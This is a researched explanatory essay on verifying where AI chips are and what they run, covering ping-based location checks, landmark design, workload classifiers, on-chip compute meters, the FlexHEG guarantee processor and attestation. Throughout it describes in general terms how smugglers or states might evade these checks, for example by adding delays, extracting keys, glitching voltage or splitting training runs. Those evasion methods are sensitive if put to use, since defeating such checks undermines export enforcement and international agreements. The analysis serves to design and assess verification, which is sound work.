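# Political will and technical readiness as constraints on AI compute verification

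## What does it mean to say that politics, not technology, holds compute verification back?

Compute verification means checking where advanced AI chips are and what their owners use them for, without relying on the owners' word. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips and wants to know when smugglers divert them to China. If rival states ever agree to limit the development of advanced AI, each will also want evidence that the others are complying. US officials already do some checking of exported chips, but they struggle to keep up. Rival states have no AI agreement to verify yet. Some people blame politics for both problems, arguing that the technology exists, or nearly does, and that legislators and diplomats have not acted. Others reply that the methods an agreement would need are still research projects, so even determined governments could not deploy them right away.

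### Why chips, and what checking them adds

An AI chip is a specialised processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. "Compute" is the processing power these chips supply, measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations of a training run. A rule often applies only above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

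AI depends on data and algorithms as much as on compute, but data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy unseen, while chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based their case for regulating compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A large cluster of chips needs a big building and a lot of electricity (10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts), so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips from buyers, and officials can count chips and work out how much they could calculate in a month. Very few companies control production. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

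Better algorithms, however, reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a rule has to cover smaller and smaller clusters to keep the same effect. Finding a data centre also doesn't by itself show what is running inside it.

A rule alone gives nobody a reason to believe that others obey it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a process in which a "prover" tries to show compliance, perhaps falsely, and a "verifier" tests what the prover declares. Without verification, a state that holds back its own AI programme risks finding that its rival did not, so it may decide not to hold back at all. But verification does not include enforcement. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and reports, and states decide how to respond to a state that cheats, mostly through the UN Security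 Council. An agreement can therefore fail for political reasons even when its verification works perfectly.

### Two jobs under one name

The debate often treats export enforcement and the verification of agreements as one problem. They make very different demands.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. Smuggling is easier because a chip designed by an American company and made in a factory abroad may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a customer. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. BIS has an interest in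 all three, but location matters most, because if a chip turns up outside the country its licence names, something has gone wrong regardless of what the chip is computing.

Partial success is also worth having. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, said that stopping smuggling completely would be impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that BIS has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Even a system that only separated the chips very likely to be where they should be from those that deserve a closer look would be an improvement.

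Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs. Besides locating declared chips, the verifier needs to know what those chips are running and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the work into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

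Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency would presumably do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That is enough to equip hundreds of large-scale AI projects, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of chips over several months.

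An export agency can tolerate a gap of that size and work through it. A state that has stopped its own programme because of an agreement probably cannot, since a single hidden cluster might defeat the agreement's purpose.

The two jobs also differ in who has leverage over whom. BIS can make location reports a condition of sale. Under an agreement, each government both inspects and is inspected. Each has model weights, code and military secrets to protect, and each has reason to distrust security features designed by the other side's companies. Avellar suggests that export enforcement could be a trial run for later agreements. That seems sensible, but it would mainly test location checks, and an agreement would also depend on checks of how chips are used and on searches for hidden sites.

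### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that politics is the obstacle has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that everything a verifier needs already exists, and only laws and agreements are missing. The weak form is that enough exists to begin, and the rest can follow once governments commit.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who used to be a particle physicist and has designed computer chips, made the strong claim for export enforcement in May 2025. He told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, agreed. Two of Reuters' sources said that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres, which gives the claim some support. But Google is tracking its own property, and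 Foster's claim was only about location. He also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid licence, which Reuters described as technically more complex.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes an argument closer to the weak claim in defending the Chip Security Act, a pending bill that would require location checks. It points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also objects that trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, a test nobody can run without first deploying the system. That objection is fair, although a prototype that works when nobody is trying to defeat it leaves open how the same software would perform under attack. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that representatives of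 Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that location verification is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement, but that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

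The disagreement is wider over agreements between rivals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that the political will is absent. Their claim, which resembles the strong one, depends on inspectors having continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had earlier written in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed were not ready and needed years of research, but that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. The two positions are compatible because how much technology an agreement needs depends on how much intrusion its parties will accept.

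Other assessments are less encouraging. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools to slow AI development deliberately.

### Ready against whom?

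Part of this disagreement comes from the word "ready". Engineers often grade a technology on a scale of nine technology readiness levels, which NASA devised for space hardware. Level 1 is a basic idea and level 9 a system in actual use. Ansari condenses the scale into four steps:

| Step | Readiness levels | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear path to a working system |
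| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering effort but no fundamental research |
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A functional prototype or a production system exists |

The top step includes prototypes, so a method can count as "currently deployable" even if nobody has deployed it. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that some compute policies were already in pilot projects while others still needed fundamental research. Ansari complains that much of the policy literature nonetheless discusses them all as if they were equally far along.

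A grade on this scale also means little without a specified opponent. Ansari distinguishes three kinds, the mildest being a company that wants to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. Such a company might modify a chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) or rearrange its computations to disguise them. Signed firmware and similar features, which high-end chips already have in some form, can in principle counter most of these tactics.

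A smuggling network belongs in Ansari's middle tier, which covers well-resourced groups outside government that work from permissive countries. Because such a group physically has the chip, it can use equipment that anyone can buy to try to infer a secret key from the chip's power consumption, or to disturb the voltage at the right moment to corrupt a licence check.

A state can do all this, and its laboratories can also open a chip, probe it and rewire its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari doubts that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would be present in a whole production run. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

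How good a check must be depends on who is trying to evade it. Against companies and smugglers, a check is good enough if evading it costs more than complying. Avellar similarly argues that an export control mechanism people can evade is still useful if it makes evasion expensive. Against a state, Ansari recommends settling for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack on a chip leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Scher and Thiergart want cheating to become orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take over a hundred times as long.

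Foster and Ansari can therefore both be right. The H100's security features were designed for cloud customers who share hardware, and they do not protect the chip itself from someone with physical access and a laboratory. They may well be adequate for detecting an ordinary smuggler. The two kinds of adversary can overlap, since a smuggling network that supplies a state might have access to that state's laboratories.

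### A test for which obstacle binds

An obstacle is a binding constraint if removing it alone would change the outcome. The outcome here is a verification system that works for a particular task and against a particular opponent. Political will means the readiness of governments to impose mandates, accept agreements, and pay for and enforce both, so it takes more than passing a law. US export controls, for example, have been law for years, yet Avellar judges that even the $450 million requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the bureau's resource gap.

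With two possible obstacles there are four cases:

| | Governments are willing | Governments are unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| A method works against the opponent | Verification goes ahead | Will binds: a mandate or treaty changes the outcome, and more research does not |
| No method works yet | Technology binds: research changes the outcome, and another treaty does not | Removing either obstacle leaves the other in place, so only removing both changes the outcome |

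Strictly speaking, neither obstacle passes the test in the bottom-right case, because removing either one alone would achieve nothing. It would be odd to conclude that nothing stands in the way, so it makes more sense to say that the two obstacles together hold verification back. Evidence that governments are unwilling therefore does not establish that politics is *the* obstacle, since governments are unwilling in both right-hand cases. Telling those cases apart requires looking at the engineering, task by task. Nor does the absence of a working system prove that one cannot be built, because companies seldom build what nobody orders.

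Scher and Thiergart in effect run half of this test by assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide, and asking what verification could then achieve. They conclude that many agreements would probably be verifiable even at short notice, given enough access, although most of the technical methods would still be years away. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, but warn that these may constrain verification before the technical limits do.

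The test holds everything else fixed, and in practice each obstacle affects the other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation is possible when

C ≤ min(G₁, G₂),

where C is the cost of the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout and G₁ and G₂ are what the two countries gain from cooperating. A cheaper method of monitoring lowers C. It can turn a refusal into an acceptance without any change in what either government wants, and an observer who had put the refusal down to a lack of will would have missed half the explanation. The condition can also lapse with time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would catch up with the frozen frontier sooner and leave less time to respond. In one of Gan's illustrative examples, cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9.

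Political will also affects which verification methods are available, because frightened governments would let inspectors into buildings that are now closed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes states' acceptance of IAEA inspections, which are expensive and intrude on sovereignty, to a strong belief that nuclear war would be intolerable. The paper assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be comparably afraid, but no one knows whether they would be. Baker and colleagues think a disaster or a near miss could frighten them that much, and cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent for quick cooperation between rivals.

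They would also pay for research. Baker and colleagues list public funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the proposed systems among the field's needs. The test therefore has to specify when the treaty would be signed. Suppose a method is unready today because nobody funded it two years ago. Technology is the binding constraint on a treaty that governments sign next month, but for one they sign in five years, the obstacle to remove now may be the missing research budget, which is a political decision.

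## Can a chip's location be checked with technology that exists today?

People who argue that politics, rather than technology, is holding back verification have their strongest case in location checks. The main method, ping-based location verification, uses how quickly a chip answers a signed message to calculate the farthest it could be from known servers. It needs ordinary servers, an internet connection and a security feature that many AI chips already have. Network researchers have used reply times to locate computers since at least 2004, but it is harder to locate a chip whose owner may be lying about where it is.

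### Timing a signed reply

The verifier starts with a set of servers in known places, which engineers call landmarks, and a register that pairs each chip with a cryptographic public key. The matching private key is inside the chip. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written partly by a vendor of location technology, describes a check in which the chip signs a challenge with that key. Step by step, it works like this:

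1. The landmark generates a random number, starts a clock and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip made the signature.
4. The verifier converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

The number has to be random because the owner of a chip in Shenzhen could otherwise have it sign thousands of answers in advance and store them on a laptop in Singapore. The signature guards against a computer close to the landmark replying in the chip's place. That computer doesn't hold the private key, so it has to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature, which lengthens the measured time. Hiding the chip behind a virtual private network also lengthens the measured time.

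No signal travels faster than light, so the elapsed time puts a ceiling on the distance:

d ≤ (t × v) / 2,

where d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer at the chip company Rambus puts the speed of pings over the internet at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds (ms). The chip is then at most 5 × 200 / 2 = 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 ms, so the chip cannot be there.

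The figure of 200 km per millisecond is a property of glass fibre, and a well-funded cheat might avoid fibre. Microwave links carry signals through the air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and some financial traders already pay for such links to save a few milliseconds. A verifier who wants a bound that no equipment can beat has to use the higher speed. The 5 ms reply then puts the chip within 750 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen. With slower replies the choice of speed starts to matter:

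| Round-trip time to Singapore | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at light speed | Does it rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went through ordinary fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The area within 500 km of Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the 5 ms reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore. That level of precision is often enough for export enforcement, because the main question is whether the chip is in China.

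Sites close to a Chinese border are harder to verify. If a licensed data centre is 100 km from the border and has a landmark beside it, the strict bound excludes the other side of the border only if the reply arrives within about 0.67 ms, including the time the chip spends computing its signature. Each extra millisecond of computing adds 150 km to the bound. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but the result would then assume that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

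### Why only a fast reply counts

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a ping by a few milliseconds, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. According to *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems*, a machine can therefore pretend to be farther from the server that pings it than it really is, but not closer. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. A reply that takes 40 ms might come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one in Singapore whose traffic is slowed by congestion or a detour through another country. Because congestion varies, the verifier can repeat the ping over several days and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is near.

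Landmarks therefore have to be near the places where chips are allowed to be. If the only landmark were in Tokyo, about 2,900 km from Shenzhen and 5,300 km from Singapore, the owner of a chip in Shenzhen could make it appear to be in Singapore by adding the right delay to its replies. A landmark in Singapore would expose the lie, because the chip could not reply to it quickly enough. If landmarks are spread widely, almost any false location is closer to at least one of them than the true location is. Each reply time also limits the chip to a circle around the landmark, so several fast replies narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

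Timing can produce an estimate of a chip's location as well as a bound on it. To make an estimate, software learns how delay usually relates to distance in a region and picks the most likely point. Published tests of this method have reached a median error below 100 km, which would answer most questions about which country a chip is in. But an owner can shift an estimate by adding well-chosen delays, whereas added delay can only loosen a bound. Estimates are therefore enough for a system built for honest customers, but a system built to catch smugglers also needs bounds, even though they are less precise.

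### How pings compare with other methods

Timing is one of several ways to find a chip. CSET's September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared it with the alternatives on four criteria. These are, roughly, whether an outsider can confirm the result (verifiability), whether the result is precise enough (accuracy), whether a dishonest owner can defeat the check (security), and whether the verifier can keep repeating it (repeatability).

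Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team reviewed five categories of method. Officials can visit the chips, have them mailed in, or inspect them by video. Companies can rely on inventory management tools. A geolocation system can find a chip by satellite, by the networks it connects to, or by the timing of its replies to pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

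Security eliminates many candidates. A video inspection depends on footage that the person under suspicion supplies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that someone can fake satellite positioning signals, and that real ones often can't get through the walls of a data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepted that pings are less precise than GPS but preferred them because they are harder to fake. That seems the right trade-off for export enforcement, where an error of 100 km usually does no harm but a forged location would make the check useless.

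Feldgoise's team at CSET compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is partly because inspectors have to travel to every site, while pinging one more chip costs very little once the landmarks are running, so the advantage of pings grows as companies install more chips. CSET concluded that a ping system with a small number of physical inspections would probably be most effective.

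The simulations are good evidence for ranking pings above inspections. They are weaker evidence of how many smuggled chips a real system would catch. That depends on how many smugglers would learn to evade the system, and nobody has observed smugglers trying to.

The absolute cost is more open to disagreement. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The gap between that figure and CSET's "non-trivial cost" is probably due in part to scope, since CSET has in mind a central system with its own operator, reporting servers and inspectors to follow up leads. If the IAPS figure is even roughly right, money is a minor obstacle, because the chips in a single large cluster cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

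### Who runs the system

A ping can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but that is only useful if somebody knows whether the chip should be there. Each resale makes the records less reliable, so CSET recommends that a single entity be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, and for reporting any chip found elsewhere. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

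CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to operate the landmarks and the reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would be collecting evidence against its own customers. At first, CSET would let each responsible company choose its own method, so that industry could develop and test several. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best method or leave the choice open. CSET treats the technology as good enough to start using but still in need of testing, which is close to the weak form of the claim that politics is the obstacle.

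The signing key can also sit in ordinary software, firmware or dedicated hardware. CSET examined all three, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical analysis by Mark Dalton. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it would do nothing about chips already in the field. CSET prefers firmware, which a manufacturer can update after sale and which is harder to tamper with than ordinary software. The firmware would use the chip's trusted execution environment, a secure area isolated from the main operating system that can prove the chip's identity, but some export-controlled chips don't have one.

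CSET also acknowledges loss of connectivity as a limit. R Street objects that the tracking system would give attackers two new targets. One is the chip's secure area, which exists to protect confidential work and which the scheme would connect to a network. The other is the landmark servers, between 39 and 500 in CSET's analysis, which attackers could flood with traffic.

Engineers would need to address the concern about the secure area carefully, because a mistake in new firmware could affect every chip that installs it. But the secure area may not need its own network connection. The host computer could pass the challenge to the chip and send the signature back, much as it does today when a cloud customer asks a chip to prove its identity.

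An attack on the landmarks could stop compliant chips from confirming where they are, or slow their replies until they looked suspicious, leaving investigators with many false leads. It could not by itself make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, because extra delay never makes a chip look closer to a landmark. A landmark fully controlled by an attacker would be more dangerous, since it could record a false time. The verifier can reduce that risk by requiring fast replies to more than one landmark.

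### What exists now, and whether anyone has attacked it

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and Dorsey (2026), *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022 without this use in mind, so the demonstrations indicate that a widely deployed chip can take part in the exchange without new hardware. There appears to be no public account of anyone trying to cheat in these demonstrations, for instance by passing off an H100 in one country as being in another.

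Google reportedly tracks the location of its own chips, which suggests that such tracking is practical in daily operation for a very large company. But Google's system doesn't have to deal with an owner who lies about where the chips are, and no test against a dishonest owner is publicly known.

Nvidia's software is the closest thing to a product. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built a location feature and shown it privately, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The feature would use the chip's confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would be about as precise as other internet-based location services. According to TechInformed, Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because Blackwell has stronger security,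 and was exploring options for older chips. Nvidia presented the software as an optional service to help data centre operators keep their chips running.

The package, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Converge Digest (2026) reported that it is free and works on Blackwell, the older Hopper generation (which includes the H100), and the newer Vera Rubin systems. An operator installs a small program on each machine, and the program streams data about the chips to a service in Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says this release has three main areas: inventory, alerts and health checks, and attestation, in which a chip provides signed evidence of its identity or software. Operators can view their chips grouped by the physical or cloud location in which they enrolled the machines.

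A location that a customer enters at enrolment is much weaker evidence than a timed reply. Fleet Intelligence in this form resembles the inventory tools that CSET found insufficiently secure, although the attestation makes it harder to report a chip that doesn't exist. It is also designed for cooperative users. A smuggler's customer can decline to install the program, and there is no public record of a test in which an operator tried to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence does show that collecting signed reports from large numbers of chips is now a routine commercial service. That removes one possible objection to a mandate, that nobody could run such a system at scale.

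None of the three cases includes a hostile test, though one would be fairly simple to arrange. A team of engineers would get a few chips, several months and a budget comparable to a smuggling ring's profits, and would try to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. The keys are an obvious target because, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adversaries with physical access to a chip can potentially extract them. They propose identifying each chip by distinctive characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key, and in small tests their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. A hostile test of the whole system would require money and Nvidia's cooperation more than any scientific advance, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the technology cannot work, but it does mean that nobody yet knows how much evasion would cost.

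### What the answers are good for

Ping results are most useful for deciding where to send investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BIS is responsible for a million exported chips and that smugglers have diverted 2% of them. Suppose also that fast replies confirm the location of 95% of the undiverted chips and none of the diverted ones. The unconfirmed group would contain 20,000 diverted chips and 49,000 undiverted ones. Most chips in that group would be false alarms, but an inspector who picked one at random would have a 29% chance of finding a diverted chip, about fourteen times the 2% chance of a random pick from the whole million.

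The same reasoning supports Avellar's proposal to use pings as the first line of detection and send inspectors where something looks wrong. IAPS also expected regulators to use location data to focus investigations and to search for stolen or missing chips. However, the example assumes that no smuggler can fake a fast reply. If smugglers could do so cheaply, their chips would be counted as confirmed, nobody would look for them, and the system would create a false sense of security.

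Pings should also make smuggling more expensive. A relay in a permitted country doesn't help, so a smuggler has to attack the chip, keep it somewhere the timing is ambiguous, or leave it disconnected. Disconnection is the easiest option, because a cluster can train a model without an outside connection. But a disconnected chip doesn't answer pings, and its registered owner then has to explain why. A legitimate cloud company has every reason to explain, while a shell company that dissolved after the sale does not. Even then, the lack of a response may lead investigators to the distributor that supplied the shell company. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that it is impossible to know exactly how much.

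Some chips with legitimate owners also don't respond to location checks. Military contractors, banks and others may run data centres with no internet connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits for them instead. This is one reason CSET keeps physical inspections in its design. The number of inspections, and therefore the cost, will depend on how many legitimate owners keep their chips offline.

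Avellar notes that verifiers also have little visibility while chips are in shipping or in warehouses, and a chip without power can't answer a ping. If a reseller diverts a shipment before anyone installs it, the first sign may be that the chips never report from their intended address. Investigators would learn of the loss weeks or months late, when the chips might already be running in China.

Chips already sold are a larger gap. AI Frontiers suggests that a firmware update might be enough to add location checks to them. That may well be true for an H100 in a licensed data centre, but the owner has to install the update, and anyone holding a smuggled H100 has good reason not to. Firmware cannot add the checks to chips that lack the necessary secure area. A mandate would therefore work best on future sales. For the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers may already have moved into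 China, it would at most help officials work out which ones are missing.

Location checks also do not show how an owner uses a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this as a privacy benefit, because the software confirms an approximate region without giving anyone access to models, data or computations. Under an agreement to limit training, however, a chip in its declared building would pass every location check even while training a forbidden model.

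## Can a verifier tell what a chip is being used for?

The speed of light limits how far an owner can misstate a chip's location, but no law of physics similarly helps a verifier tell permitted computing from forbidden computing. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is training a model (adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behaviour) or running a finished model to answer questions (called inference). To find out which is happening, a verifier needs evidence from inside the data centre, and most of that evidence is secret.

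### Secrets, and whom to trust

An agreement might require that certain chips run only inference, that the model running on them has passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. These examples come from Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A verifier could check any of these requirements by reading the weights, code and data, but each side wants to keep those secret.

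In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the inspected government and all its companies work together to cheat, and the inspecting government and all its companies work together to steal secrets.

There is also reason to distrust the chip's maker, because nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of backdoors. Cankaya therefore treats every processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically.

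The verifier does have one advantage. A state that cheats while staying inside an agreement has to escape detection every time, whereas the verifier needs to catch it only once. On this reasoning, cheating does not pay when

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L is what the cheat loses if caught and G is the expected gain. If L is large, checking a random sample can be enough, which matters because checking everything would be far too expensive.

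### Reading signals from outside the chip

The least intrusive approach is to infer the type of work from its side effects. Training tends to draw high power for long periods and to move a lot of data between chips. Software can learn these patterns from past jobs and use them to classify new jobs. Ansari reports that such classifiers, trained on records from an MIT computing cluster, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used cluster-wide power consumption and network traffic, along with processor and memory activity on individual machines.

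That result applies to cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who disguises training as something else. Even with honest operators, a 5% error rate is high. If the error rate were the same for every type of workload, a data centre that ran 10,000 inference jobs a day would set off about 500 false alarms daily.

An owner could try to evade the classifier in several ways, such as running dummy calculations to change the power pattern or training at separate sites that seldom communicate. The clusters that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the better ones, so part of the training is inference.

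Power readings alone are even weaker evidence, because climate simulations and financial models can also keep a cluster busy for weeks. Ansari found no published figures for how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

An external meter doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May. It suggests that external measurements are likely to withstand some kinds of manipulation better than reports from hardware in an adversary's data centre. A coarse power reading also reveals little about a model, so rivals can accept it more easily. At the workshop, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described initial work on the power signatures of AI chips.

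Sensors may be more useful for checking the total amount of computing than for identifying individual jobs. Suppose a data centre's power use implies 100 units of computing in a month, but its declared jobs account for only 80. The owner then has to explain the other 20. The best way to hide them is to declare inefficient code, so that a job needing 60 units appears to need 80. To catch this, the verifier has to know how efficiently the job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list that kind of modelling among the open research problems.

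### Counting operations on the chip

A verifier could compare the reading from a meter inside the chip with a compute threshold. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Using these counters as the meter is the cheapest option, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a hostile owner and suggests using them for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate.

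A design by Petrie, which Ansari reviews in detail, would be harder to defeat. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block meters the chip's computation against an allowance and disables a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance runs out, unless a new signed licence arrives.

It might seem that all these blocks would take up too much of the chip. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, on an H100 with 80 billion transistors, the calculation is

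(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors is too few for a block that also has to resist attacks through power measurements and sudden voltage changes. But if each block were four times as large, the total would be only 2%, so silicon area isn't the obstacle.

No working prototype exists, and the blocks would be spread across the chip with no single protective barrier around them. They would also have to be designed into new chips, so they would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use.

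Even a perfect count of compute would be enough to verify compliance with only some rules. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a threshold meant for large runs would miss it. An owner could also split one run into many. Ansari cites an analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each meter would be accurate, but the verifier would need some way to link the jobs. For reasons like these, Cankaya expects total FLOP, or the share of compute that goes to training, to be too coarse a measure to expose covert development.

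### A sealed processor beside the chip

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) proposal would put the monitoring in a separate "guarantee processor". A tamper-proof enclosure would hold this processor and the AI chip, and all instructions and data going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

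Because the guarantee processor would observe everything the chip receives and sends, it could support much more specific claims than a meter could. It could link the work of several chips without counting any of it twice, record fingerprints of the training data, and help show that certain operations did not happen. The owner could prove these things without giving the verifier the model.

Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that some version is feasible, but they accept that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules. Ansari lists it among the mechanisms with no working prototype, so it has not yet been tested against an attacker. No one has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor. The slowdown could decide whether companies accept the design, since the speed of those connections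 is a large part of what they pay for.

FlexHEG's designers recommend building the guarantee processor from open-source designs so that each side can look for weaknesses. This would help, but it wouldn't show that the factory had followed the published design. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and check whether its physical layout matches that design. Without one, a state would still have to trust the guarantee processor's manufacturer.

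### Signed statements about software

Attestation is further along because cloud customers already pay for it. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each H100 chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware is validly signed, and it can then issue a signed report about its state and the software it has loaded. The verifier compares the report with the expected values. In principle, this could show that an operator is running the exact model that passed a safety test, without revealing the model.

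*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods. Demand for such proof is partly commercial, because AI companies want to know that nobody has tampered with a deployed model. The workshop summary notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

The H100's features don't protect it from an owner with a laboratory. Intel's SGX, an earlier technology of the same kind for ordinary processors, was the target of a series of published attacks, including Plundervolt, which exploited changes in voltage. Current versions of the technology for AI chips are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

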